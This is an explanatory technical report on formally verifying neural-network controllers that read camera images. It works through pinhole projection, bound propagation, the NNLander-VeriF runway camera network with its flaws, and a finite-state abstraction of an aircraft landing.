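# Verifying vision-based controllers with camera projection and rendering models

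## The control loop and the pinhole camera

A vision-based controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images into vehicle commands such as steer left, pitch up or brake. Engineers use such controllers in cars, drones and experimental aircraft landing systems. They can test one on thousands of simulated trips, but those tests don't show what happens on other trips. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the vehicle stays safe from every starting position in some range. Tools for such proofs work reasonably well when the controller reads a few numbers, such as position and speed. When it reads images, the proof must also account for how the camera produces them. The methods described here use an explicit model of how a scene forms an image, and verify that model together with the network.

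Vehicle, camera and controller form a loop. Write $s_t$ for the state of the vehicle at time step $t$; for an aircraft on approach this might be its pitch angle and three position coordinates. The camera $C$ maps the state to an image, the network $N$ maps the image to a command, and the dynamics $f$ map state and command to the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; N(C(s_t))\big)$$

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) both start from this equation, though with different letters. Some systems split $N$ into a perception network that estimates the state from the image and a conventional controller that acts on the estimate, but the equation keeps the same form.

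Engineers have equations of motion for $f$ and know every weight in $N$, but nobody has a formula for $C$, the map from states to images. A real camera's image depends on the paint on the runway, the grass, the weather and the sun.

### Reachable sets and sound answers

Safety proofs for a loop like this usually rely on its reachable set, which is all the states the closed-loop system can reach from a given set of starting states. If that set contains no unsafe states, such as being on the grass beside the runway, the system is safe.

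Computing the exact set of reachable states is rarely feasible, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If none of its states put the aircraft on the grass, the aircraft will stay off the grass, but if any do, the result is inconclusive because those states may be unreachable.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard vocabulary for verification methods. A method is sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. Most methods for vision-based loops are sound but not complete. Soundness is relative to a model of the system, so if the camera model is wrong, a sound method can return "holds" even though the real aircraft violates the property.

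Over-approximation is worse in a control loop than in a single pass through a network, because the slack in one step's output becomes part of the next step's input. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that this conservatism compounds over time. If each step makes the enclosure 10% too wide and the errors multiply, the enclosure is nearly seven times as wide as it should be after twenty steps. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) compares two ways to run the calculation. A tool can bound one step and feed the result back in, $T$ times over, or it can build one large graph containing $T$ copies of the loop and bound that in a single pass. Unrolling the loop into one graph can give tighter sets but takes more computation.

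### What a neural network verifier answers

Most networks in this subject are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and then replaces every negative entry with zero. The last step is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The smallest example in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) is $\max(0, 2x+1)$, which gives 3 at $x=1$ and 0 at $x=-1$. A ReLU network with any number of layers computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases.

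A neural network verifier takes a network $g$, a set of inputs $\mathcal X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $\mathcal Y$, and tries to determine whether $g(x)$ is in $\mathcal Y$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal X$. For most properties of interest, one can fold the condition into the last layer and ask whether $g(x)\ge 0$ for all $x$ in $\mathcal X$. Finding the exact minimum of $g$ is NP-complete in general, but *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that any sound lower bound of zero or above is enough for a proof.

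The workhorse for such bounds is linear bound propagation, and a toy controller is enough to show how it works. Let $x$ be a car's sideways offset from the centre line, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and let the output be a throttle setting that falls as the car strays to either side:

$$y = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose we want to verify that $y$ is always at least zero. The crudest approach, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Each ReLU here lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives $y \ge 1.5-1-1 = -0.5$, which doesn't show whether $y$ can be negative. The bound includes the case where both neurons equal 1, which would require the car to be at the far left and the far right of the road at once.

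Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on $x$. Take a ReLU whose input runs from some $l<0$ to some $u>0$. Its graph lies on or below the straight line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$, which has slope $u/(u-l)$. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$ the slope is one half, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x).$$

Substituting both lines gives $y \ge 1.5 - \tfrac12(x+1) - \tfrac12(1-x) = 0.5$. The $x$ terms cancel, and the property holds.

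The bound of 0.5 is exact at the two ends of the range but 1 too low in the middle, where the true output is 1.5. Such gaps accumulate in a deep network. Splitting the range fixes this. On the half from 0 to 1, the first ReLU is $x$ and the second is 0, so $y=1.5-x$ exactly. Verifiers that alternate between splitting and bounding use a method called branch and bound.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) turned line substitution into a general algorithm called CROWN. CROWN works backwards from the output, choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron by the sign of the weight multiplying its output. It could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

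The approach still leads the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a descendant of CROWN with branch and bound came first in the 2026 round of the annual verifier competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A method that is sound on paper can still be unsound in code, partly because many proofs assume exact real arithmetic while the networks run on rounded floating-point numbers. In the same competition, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, had at least one answer that the organisers logged as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample.

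### Why the camera blocks the proof

The obvious way to use a verifier is to take a photograph, let every pixel vary by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$, and verify the network over all the resulting images. This describes the images directly, without modeling the camera. Much of the research on robustness to image changes takes this approach. In typical image problems in the competition, $\varepsilon$ is between 1/255 and 8/255 of the full brightness range.

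Allowing each pixel to vary by up to $\varepsilon$ describes sensor noise reasonably well but motion poorly. Turning a camera sideways by an angle $\alpha$ shifts whatever was at the centre of the image by $f\tan\alpha$ pixels, where $f$ now stands for the focal length in pixels, which sets the camera's zoom. With $f=250$, a one-degree turn shifts it by more than four pixels. Where a white marking borders dark ground, this shift changes pixels from dark to bright. A pixel range can cover that change only if $\varepsilon$ is nearly 1. A range that wide admits almost every image of that size, including random noise and unrelated photographs, and no useful controller behaves safely on all of them.

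*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem geometrically. Natural images form a thin, curved surface inside the space of all possible pixel grids. A camera movement traces a path along this surface, while a pixel range is a ball that extends in every direction and contains mostly noise.

Mixing photographs doesn't help much either. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) verifies over every weighted average of a handful of images. This works well for brightness and contrast but, according to the paper itself, fails to capture changes of viewpoint. The average of two views of a runway shows two faint runways, not one runway in an intermediate position. And when the camera turns, part of the scene leaves the frame on one side while a part that wasn't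 in the first photograph enters on the other, as Shifman and Weiss (2024) stress in *Lost in Translation*.

One can still use pixel ranges by computing them from real camera movements, but the movements have to be tiny. The competition has a benchmark that does this with scans of indoor rooms. Its camera shifts by around 0.01 millimetres or rotates by around 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft flying at 60 metres a second travels 0.01 millimetres in less than a microsecond.

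The methods in this report replace the camera with an explicit map $C$ from states to images, then verify the composed network $N(C(s))$, whose input is a state $s$. The verifier then searches a box with perhaps four dimensions instead of an image space with thousands, and each point in the box is a state the vehicle might be in. For a runway, the map can be a projection simple enough to write as network layers. For a scene reconstructed from photographs, it is a renderer. Related work trains an image generator to serve as the map.

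*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several methods that avoid modelling the camera by leaving out the image altogether. Some replace the camera and perception network with a table of the network's error rates, and others with a bound on its error that engineers fit to recorded data. These methods can handle much larger networks, but their guarantees hold only for conditions the data cover. A geometric model depends instead on an assumption about the scene. If the real runway has a shadow across it and the modelled one doesn't, the proof doesn't cover the resulting image.

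Accurate geometry also doesn't guarantee a good result. Durand and colleagues modelled camera motion over flat scenes exactly and applied the model to a network that detects whether a runway is visible. They could certify 16% of test images against shifts of 10 cm, and only 1% against rotations of one degree. Nobody had trained the network for robustness. Some of the failures probably reflect real fragility and others loose pixel bounds, but the percentages alone don't show how many failures come from each.

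### From a point on the runway to a pixel

The simplest explicit camera model is the pinhole camera, in which light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole and lands on a flat sensor. Real lenses distort the image slightly, but verification work usually assumes that the distortion is known, so that software can undo it first.

Take a point $p=(X,Y,Z)$, measured from an origin on the runway, with $X$ across it, $Y$ up and $Z$ along it. The camera sits at position $c$ with an orientation that a rotation matrix $R$ describes. To express the point from the camera's position, subtract $c$ and rotate:

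$$p' = R(p-c) = Rp + t, \qquad t=-Rc$$

For an aircraft that pitches by an angle $\theta$ and does not roll or yaw, which is the case Santa Cruz and Shoukry treat, the rotation is

$$R=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&\cos\theta&\sin\theta\\0&-\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{bmatrix}.$$

Call the result $p'=(x',y',z')$. The point now lies $x'$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $z'$ metres ahead, and $z'$ is its depth. The ray from the point to the hole forms a triangle with sides $x'$ and $z'$. Inside the camera the same ray forms a smaller triangle of the same shape, whose depth is the focal length $F$, the distance from hole to sensor. The ray therefore lands $F x'/z'$ from the centre of the sensor. (It lands upside down, strictly speaking, and the usual convention flips the image back.)

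To get from metres on the sensor to pixels, multiply by the number of pixels per metre, $\rho$. The product $f=\rho F$ is the focal length in pixels. Then add the coordinates $(u_0,v_0)$ of the image centre, because pixel counting starts in a corner. The intrinsic matrix $K$ collects these constants, which belong to the camera and stay fixed wherever it goes:

$$\begin{bmatrix}a\\b\\w\end{bmatrix}=K\,p',\qquad K=\begin{bmatrix}f&0&u_0\\0&-f&v_0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

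The minus sign is there because pixel rows count downwards while $Y$ points up. The third entry, $w$, is just the depth $z'$, and dividing by it gives the position in the image:

$$u=\frac{a}{w}=u_0+f\,\frac{x'}{z'},\qquad v=\frac{b}{w}=v_0-f\,\frac{y'}{z'}$$

For a point on the ground ($Y=0$) and a pitching aircraft, the horizontal coordinate is $u=u_0+f\,(X+t_x)/(Z\cos\theta+t_z)$, where $t_x$ and $t_z$ are entries of $t$. The camera then rounds $u$ and $v$ down to whole numbers, which identify one pixel. In Santa Cruz and Shoukry's black-and-white camera, a pixel is 1 if any point on the runway's edge lines projects into it, and 0 otherwise. Points outside the frame do not affect the image.

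Suppose $f=250$ pixels and the camera points along the centreline of a runway 40 m wide, so that the edges lie 20 m to either side. At a depth of 2,000 m, the edges appear $250\times 20/2000=2.5$ pixels left and right of the image centre, and the runway is 5 pixels wide. At 500 m, the edges are 10 pixels from the centre and the runway is 20 pixels wide. The width in pixels is $10{,}000/z'$, so flying 100 m closer widens the runway by about a quarter of a pixel from 2,000 m, but by five pixels from 500 m.

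### Division and rounding

For a fixed orientation, everything in the projection is a matrix product or an addition except the division and the rounding, and a verifier handles products with fixed matrices without any loss. (Pitch brings in sines and cosines too, but those are smooth and change little over small angles.)

Dividing by depth produces a curve, which a ReLU network can only approximate because it is piecewise linear. Linear bounds can enclose the curve, but how tightly they fit depends on the range of depths. For depths from 500 m to 2,000 m, the linear upper bound on the runway's width in the image falls from 20 pixels to 5. At 1,000 m the bound is 15 pixels, while the true width is 10. Splitting the range into partitions, small cells that are verified separately, tightens the bound but leaves many more cells to check. Between 500 m and 600 m, the bound exceeds the true width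 by at most about 0.15 of a pixel. The division also fails if the range includes zero depth, because the projected point goes to infinity there. Durand and colleagues had to rule this out for each pixel before their bounds were valid. In their experiments, the problem arose only at turns of 72 degrees or more, far outside the range they were verifying.

Rounding also makes the output jump. If $u_0$ is a whole number, the right-hand edge of the runway stays in the same column of pixels as the aircraft descends from a depth of 2,500 m to 1,667 m, and then a further metre moves it into the next column. A cell of positions that straddles the jump contains images with the pixel dark and images with it bright, so a verifier that bounds each pixel separately has to allow the whole range from 0 to 1, however small the cell. Durand and colleagues avoid the jump by blending neighbouring pixels of a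 reference photograph, which makes each pixel value change gradually as the camera moves. A model that keeps the rounding still has the jumps, but its image doesn't change at all between them. For that one edge of the runway, a single column of pixels covers more than 800 m of the approach.

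## Writing the camera as a neural network for a runway

This approach to verification starts with NNLander-VeriF, in which Santa Cruz and Shoukry wrote the camera as a ReLU network. They derived its weights by hand from the geometry instead of training it. Any verifier for ReLU networks can then check the camera and controller together as a single network.

The scene contains only two parallel line segments, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long, which represent the edges of the runway. It has no horizon, grass or centreline. The camera is the black-and-white one described earlier, with an image of $q\times q$ pixels. The aircraft pitches but doesn't roll or yaw.

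### Moving the division out of the network

A ReLU network can exactly compute any continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces. This result appears in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016), and Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) recall it in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*. Division by depth isn't such a function. In the earlier example the runway was $10{,}000/z'$ pixels wide, and a straight line meets that curve in at most two points, so a network with a thousand straight pieces is still wrong at almost every depth. Adding neurons shrinks the error but never removes it, and a proof would have to account for the remaining error.

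Santa Cruz and Shoukry get round this by dividing before the network starts. Take the left edge of the runway, which runs from $(X_L,0,Z_0)$ to $(X_L,0,Z_1)$. Project both ends with the pinhole equations, skip the rounding, and use the results as new coordinates for the aircraft:

$$\zeta_1=u_0+f\,\frac{X_L+t_x}{Z_0\cos\theta+t_z},\qquad \zeta_2=v_0-f\,\frac{Z_0\sin\theta+t_y}{Z_0\cos\theta+t_z}$$

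$$\zeta_3=u_0+f\,\frac{X_L+t_x}{Z_1\cos\theta+t_z},\qquad \zeta_4=v_0-f\,\frac{Z_1\sin\theta+t_y}{Z_1\cos\theta+t_z}$$

$$\zeta_5=\zeta_1\zeta_4-\zeta_2\zeta_3$$

The near end of the left edge lands at $(\zeta_1,\zeta_2)$ in the image and the far end at $(\zeta_3,\zeta_4)$. The fifth coordinate supplies the combination of products that the pixel test uses, since a ReLU network can't multiply two inputs exactly either. The right edge has a similar set of coordinates.

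The division is now part of the map from states to coordinates, which the paper calls $h$. It returns when we rewrite the equations of motion in terms of $\zeta$, and a proof about a whole landing has to handle it there.

Rewriting the motion also requires recovering the state from $\zeta$. The paper states that $h$ is bijective, meaning that each $\zeta$ comes from exactly one state, and omits the proof for brevity. It then concludes that a landing satisfies a property in the new coordinates exactly when it does in the old ones.

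The claim is nearly right. Both ends of the edge have the same sideways offset from the camera, $a=X_L+t_x$. If $a$ isn't zero, the horizontal image coordinate of each end gives its depth as a multiple of $a$, and the vertical coordinate then gives its height as a multiple of $a$. Only $a$ is still unknown, and the known length of the runway determines it.

If $a$ is zero, the aircraft is in line with the left edge, and the argument fails because $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_3$ both equal $u_0$ at every depth. Suppose the focal length is 200 pixels and the image centre is at (8, 8). A level aircraft in line with the edge, 20 m up and 1,000 m from the runway, gives the end points (8, 12) and (8, 9). An aircraft 50 m up and 2,000 m away, with its nose 0.29 degrees down, gives the same two points. Adding the right edge's coordinates removes the ambiguity, since its near end is 8 pixels horizontally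 from the centre in the first case and 4 in the second. The problem also doesn't affect the paper's landing experiment unless the aircraft starts in line with an edge, because its sideways position never changes.

### Testing one pixel

The network now has to turn the two end points of the projected line into an image in which every pixel the line passes through is on. It tests each pixel separately and turns it on if the line crosses any of the pixel's four sides.

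Two segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the line through the other. For the pixel side from corner $A$ to corner $B$, four numbers settle this:

$$O_1=\zeta_1(A_y-B_y)+\zeta_2(B_x-A_x)+A_xB_y-A_yB_x$$

$$O_2=\zeta_3(A_y-B_y)+\zeta_4(B_x-A_x)+A_xB_y-A_yB_x$$

$$O_3=-\zeta_1A_y+\zeta_2A_x+\zeta_3A_y-\zeta_4A_x+\zeta_5$$

$$O_4=-\zeta_1B_y+\zeta_2B_x+\zeta_3B_y-\zeta_4B_x+\zeta_5$$

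The signs of $O_1$ and $O_2$ show which side of the line $AB$ the near and far ends of the runway edge are on. The signs of $O_3$ and $O_4$ show which side of the runway edge the corners $A$ and $B$ are on. The segments cross if $O_1$ and $O_2$ have opposite signs and so do $O_3$ and $O_4$.

A pixel's corners are fixed, so $A_x$, $A_y$, $B_x$ and $B_y$ are constants and all four formulas are linear in the five coordinates. A single network layer can compute them, with the corner positions as its weights.

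To compare signs, the network uses absolute values. The quantity $|a|+|b|-|a+b|$ is zero when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, and twice the smaller of $|a|$ and $|b|$ when their signs differ. For 3 and −5 it is $3+5-2=6$. Two ReLUs make an absolute value, and an absolute value makes a minimum:

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad \min(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}-\frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

Each side of the pixel yields two comparisons, and both must be positive for the line to cross that side, so the network takes the smaller one as the side's score. The 2022 paper describes merging the four scores by taking their minimum, but with scores defined this way, the minimum would be positive only if the line crossed all four sides at once. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) sets out the layers again. Each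 pixel has 16 linear values, 8 sign comparisons and 4 minima, and a final ReLU layer reduces the four minima to one number, which can be done by adding them.

This example works through one pixel of a 16-by-16-pixel image centred at (8, 8), with a focal length of 200 pixels again. The aircraft is level and on the centreline, 25 m up and 1,000 m from the runway. The runway's left edge is 20 m to the left of the centreline and runs from a depth of 1,000 m to 4,000 m. Its near and far ends project to (4, 13) and (7, 9.25), so $\zeta_5=4\times 9.25-13\times 7=-54$. The pixel has corners $A=(5,11)$, $B=(6,11)$, $C=(6,12)$ and $D=(5,12)$. Row numbers increase downwards, so $AB$ is the top side.

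| Side | $O_1$ | $O_2$ | Comparison | $O_3$ | $O_4$ | Comparison | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $AB$ (top) | 2 | −1.75 | 3.5 | −2.25 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| $BC$ (right) | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $CD$ (bottom) | −1 | 2.75 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| $DA$ (left) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | −2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The line enters through the left side and exits through the top. The total is 4.5, which is positive, so the pixel is on.

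### The size of the camera network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry count $68\times q\times q$ ReLU neurons for each line. By the identities above, 48 of the 68 compute absolute values, because each of the four sides needs two comparisons, each comparison uses three absolute values, and each absolute value takes two neurons. The other 20 compute the minima and do the merging.

| Image | Neurons for one line | Neurons for both lines |
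|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 17,408 | 34,816 |
| 200 × 200 | 2,720,000 | 5,440,000 |

The experiments use the 16 × 16 image, and the controller has two layers of 128 neurons. Even at that resolution, the camera network has 136 times as many neurons as the controller. The paper lists the number of pixels as one limit on how far the method scales.

These totals overstate the difficulty of verification somewhat. The difficulty comes mainly from neurons that can switch between zero and positive within the range of states under test. When a pixel is far from the runway line, all four of its corners stay on the same side, the comparison of $O_3$ and $O_4$ is exactly zero, and the verifier has little left to split into cases. The construction also repeats work, because neighbouring pixels share corners but the network computes each pixel's values separately. For one line in a 16 × 16 image, it computes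 2,048 times which side of the line a corner is on, though the image has only 289 corners.

Mitra and colleagues raise a different objection, that the camera model is specific to one environment and must be rebuilt for another. A second plain runway requires little rebuilding. The runway's length and position and the focal length appear only in $h$, and the weights of the pixel test are corner positions. A different runway therefore changes the formulas for $\zeta$ but not the network, though the controller may well need retraining. Anything that isn't a straight line needs a new network, and an object that can hide another needs a different kind of model.

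### Whether it reproduces the camera exactly

The paper says it is "direct to show" that the network produces the same images as the pinhole camera, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry repeat in 2023 that the two are mathematically equal. But they differ at the pixel in the worked example, where the camera records 1 and the network outputs 4.5.

Rescaling doesn't help, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously, while pixel values in a black-and-white image jump between 0 and 1. As the aircraft in the example descends from 25 m, the line moves towards the pixel's top left corner and leaves the pixel at 20 m. The camera records 1 until the line leaves and 0 after that, but the network's output falls gradually, from 4.5 at 25 m to 1.8 at 21 m and 0.18 at 20.1 m.

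This difference could make the verification unsound. If the real controller receives zeros and ones, a proof about the composed network covers images the camera never takes and omits the ones it does. The problem doesn't arise in a simulation that feeds the controller the network's own output, but the proof then applies only to the simulation.

The network still needs a threshold that turns every positive score into 1. Two more ReLUs can approximate it with a steep ramp, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ks)-\mathrm{ReLU}(ks-1)$ for a score $s$ and a large constant $k$, which is correct except for scores between 0 and $1/k$. No ReLU network can eliminate this error entirely, but a verifier can handle a true threshold soundly by treating it as a separate operation. If the score is zero across the whole range of states, the pixel is 0; if the score is positive throughout, the pixel is 1; otherwise the pixel may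 be anything from 0 to 1. This loses some precision near the edges of the line but leaves out no real image. The later version for polygons, in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026), has an explicit threshold at the output.

Even with a threshold, the network fails when the line passes exactly through a corner. One of the four numbers is then zero, so the comparison is zero and the network detects no crossing. The textbook algorithm has an extra branch for this case, described in Bruda's (2023) geometry lecture notes, but the network omits it. For example, when the camera is level, on the centreline and exactly 20 m up, both runway edges run along the diagonals of the pixels. Every score is zero, and the runway vanishes from the image at any distance. This happens only at that exact height. A range of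 heights around 20 m includes nearby heights with positive scores, so the three-way rule allows those pixels any value from 0 to 1, which covers the correct image.

A distant runway causes a more serious problem. Suppose the aircraft is 20 km out and 290 m up, still level and on the centreline. The left edge then runs from (7.80, 10.90) to (7.83, 10.52), entirely inside one pixel. It crosses none of the pixel's sides, so the score is zero, and the same happens to the right edge in the next pixel. The camera records two lit pixels, but the network outputs a black image. Because the score is zero over a whole region of states, tighter bounds on it don't help, and a verifier could declare the aircraft safe without checking the image the camera would record. This is easily fixed by adding a test for whether an end of the line lies inside the pixel, which takes a few more ReLUs, or by excluding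 such distant states from the proof. A finer image only increases the distance at which the problem begins.

The network also fails once the aircraft has crossed the start of the runway, because the near end of each edge is then behind the camera. That end has negative depth, and dividing by a negative depth moves the projected point to the opposite side of the image centre. At 100 m past the start and 10 m up, the near end of the left edge lands at (48, −12), above and to the right of the frame. The network draws the left edge from its far end up into the sky, when it should run down towards the bottom left corner. A proof that includes such states is unsound unless the model first cuts off the part of the line behind the camera.

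The new coordinates introduce a different kind of error. Verifiers usually take a box as input, with a separate range for each coordinate, and many points in such a box match no state. Both ends of a runway edge have the same sideways offset, so while both are ahead of the camera they must fall on the same side of the image centre, with the far end closer to it. Only a quarter of all pairs $(\zeta_1,\zeta_3)$ in the 16-pixel image satisfy this. The rest describe runways that slant in impossible directions. Including them can make a proof fail because of an image that no aircraft could record, but it can't hide a real violation, so it only makes the verification more conservative.

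The product term makes the boxes looser still. If each of the first four coordinates in the worked example varies by half a pixel either way, $\zeta_5$ can lie anywhere from −70.6 to −37.4. If the verifier treats $\zeta_5$ as an independent input, its range for $O_3$ at corner $A$ runs from −34.9 to 30.4. Keeping the product tied to its factors narrows that range to about −5.6 to 1.1. The wider range leaves the sign of $O_3$ undetermined at many more corners, and so more pixels undecided.

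Shrinking the range of $\zeta_5$ to match the others gives a cube with a half-width of 0.5 in all five coordinates. This cube covers $\zeta_5$ only from −54.5 to −53.5, so it misses many states whose other four coordinates lie within its bounds. A sound proof must cover the full range of $\zeta_5$, either with one box or with cubes stacked along that coordinate.

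## Checking a whole landing with the composed network

The composed network gives the control command for any state of the aircraft, but only for one time step. The landing in Santa Cruz and Shoukry's example takes 1,000 time steps, and chaining that many copies of the loop into one graph would produce a network with about 35 million ReLU neurons. NNLander-VeriF avoids this by dividing the range of states into cells and modeling the flight as a small state machine that moves between them. The network verifier then only has to show that the composed network issues similar commands throughout each cell.

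### From cells to a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is a list of states with arrows showing which state can follow which. Here each state stands for one cell. Each arrow comes from a simulation that starts the aircraft at the centre of a cell, runs the composed network once to get the command, and applies the equations of motion for one time step. The arrow points to the cell where the aircraft ends up.

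A car drifting across a road makes a smaller example. The car is $p$ metres from the centre line, and each step moves it sideways by the command $u$, so $p_{t+1}=p_t+u_t$. The car is off the road when it is more than 2.5 m from the centre line. Five cells, each 1 m wide, cover the road, with centres at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the controller steers halfway back to the centre line from each cell's centre, the command at 2 m is −1 and the car moves to 1 m. The machine therefore has an arrow from cell 2 to cell 1, and none of its arrows leads off the road.

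These arrows describe only cars that start exactly at a centre. A car at 2.4 m starts from a different position and its camera records a different image, so its controller might issue a very different command.

### Enlarging the arrows to cover the whole cell

To cover the other starting points, Santa Cruz and Shoukry assume that the equations of motion are incrementally forward complete. The property comes from Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010), in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*. It limits how far apart two trajectories $x$ and $x'$ can be at time $t$, given their starting points and their commands $v$ and $v'$:

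$$\|x(t)-x'(t)\|\;\le\;\beta\big(\|x(0)-x'(0)\|,\,t\big)+\gamma\big(\|v-v'\|,\,t\big)$$

The function $\beta$ accounts for different starting points and $\gamma$ for different commands. Both are zero when there is no difference and grow as the difference grows. The system doesn't have to be stable, so trajectories may spread apart forever as long as there is a known limit on how fast they do. In one vehicle model that Zamani and colleagues use, $\beta(r,t)=(1+1.267\,t)\,r$, so two vehicles that start 0.2 apart and follow the same commands are at most 0.276 apart after 0.3 seconds.

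One way to derive the two functions is to find a Lyapunov-like function, which measures the distance between two trajectories and has a known bound on its growth rate. Zamani and colleagues prove that any such function yields explicit formulas for $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

For the car, $\beta(r)=r$ and $\gamma(\mu)=\mu$ over one step. Every car in a cell starts within 0.5 m of the centre, so if its command differs from the central car's by at most $\mu$, its next position is within $0.5+\mu$ of the central car's next position.

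| Cell centre | Command there | Next position | Next positions for the whole cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | $0.5-\mu$ to $1.5+\mu$ |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | $-\mu$ to $1+\mu$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $-0.5-\mu$ to $0.5+\mu$ |

The machine now gets an arrow to every cell that the range touches. (The 2022 paper writes this rule as adding a distance to a position, which makes sense only if it means a ball of that radius. Zamani and colleagues state it as a ball, and point out that any other over-approximation of the next positions would do as well.)

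Every real trajectory follows some path of arrows, so if no path from the starting cells reaches an unsafe cell, the system is safe. A safe system can still have a path to an unsafe cell, because a path can join arrows that belong to different cars. With $\mu=0.25$, the range for cell 2 extends to 1.75 m, so the machine can stay in cell 2 indefinitely, although a car that always steers halfway back would leave after one step. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that their ball is looser than some other enclosures and that the number of cells limits the method.

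### Working backwards from the largest tolerable deviation

The obvious way to choose $\mu$ is to compute how much the network's command varies within each cell, but computing this exactly is NP-hard, and the available upper bounds are often far too large. Suppose the car's command varies by 0.25 within cell 2, but a tool can only prove that it varies by at most 1.2. The range for the cell would then extend to 2.7 m, which is off the road, and the proof would fail because the bound is too loose.

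Santa Cruz and Shoukry reverse the order. They treat $\mu$ as a free number, build a machine for a small value, check it against the specification, and keep raising $\mu$ until the machine breaks the specification. The last value that passed is $\mu_{\max}$. For the car it is 1, since cell 2 then reaches exactly 2.5 m. Only now does the network verifier come in, with one question for each cell $\Xi_i$ with centre $c_i$:

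$$\text{Is } \big|N_{\text{comp}}(\zeta)-N_{\text{comp}}(c_i)\big|\le\mu_{\max}\ \text{ for every } \zeta \text{ in } \Xi_i\,?$$

Here $N_{\text{comp}}$ is the composed network. In cell 2 the question is whether the command always lies between −2 and 0, that is, whether the car never steers outwards. A tool that starts with a bound of 1.2 can split the cell and stop as soon as its bound falls to 1, without finding the true value of 0.25. The question can still be hard in the worst case, but it is the kind that verifiers can already answer, and their bounds can be as loose as the specification allows.

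A single value of $\mu$ for all cells is stricter than some cells need. Cell 1 could tolerate a deviation of 1.5 before a car left the road, but it has to meet the limit that cell 2 sets. A separate limit for each cell would let more networks pass, though finding the best combination would take a larger search.

### Errors in the printed algorithm

The paper's text describes this procedure correctly, but its pseudocode doesn't implement it. For each cell, the final loop sets the overall answer to "unsafe" if the verifier finds an excessive deviation and to "safe" otherwise, overwriting the previous cell's result. The algorithm therefore returns "safe" whenever the final cell passes, even if an earlier cell failed.

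The search for $\mu$ also has errors. The loop raises $\mu$ after every check, including the one that fails, so it ends with a value larger than any that passed. The verifier would then test the network against a limit that is too loose. If $\mu$ exceeds its maximum while the machine still meets the specification, the loop never ends. If the smallest $\mu$ fails, the algorithm still runs the network queries and can return "safe" even though no machine passed.

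A version that matches the text would read:

1. Build and check the machine for the smallest $\mu$. If it fails, return "unknown".
2. Raise $\mu$ step by step, storing each value that passes, and stop at the first failure or at the upper limit. The last stored value is $\mu_{\max}$.
3. Ask the verifier about every cell, using $\mu_{\max}$.
4. Return "safe" if every cell passes, and "unknown" otherwise.

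The answer in the last step should be "unknown" because a large deviation only means that this proof fails for the cell, which may still be safe. These may well be mistakes in the write-up that aren't in the software.

### The landing experiment

The experiment uses a fixed-wing aircraft with three states: distance along the runway axis $z$, height $y$ and pitch $\theta$. It flies at a constant $V=25$ m/s towards the runway, and each time step lasts $\tau=0.1$ s:

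$$z_{t+1}=z_t+V\tau\cos\theta_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+V\tau\sin\theta_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\tau u_t$$

The command $u$ is the pitch rate in radians per second. Santa Cruz and Shoukry trained the controller by imitation learning, fitting it to recorded landings. The camera takes 16 × 16 images. The grid spans three of the image coordinates from the previous section, $\zeta_1$, $\zeta_2$ and $\zeta_3$, each from 0 to 16, and has $16^3=4{,}096$ cells.

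They built machines for seven values of $\mu$ from 0.1 to 1.1, and report 1.1 as $\mu_{\max}$. Building and checking a machine took 2,000 seconds for the smallest value and 7,000 for the largest, so the whole search took roughly 5 to 12 hours.

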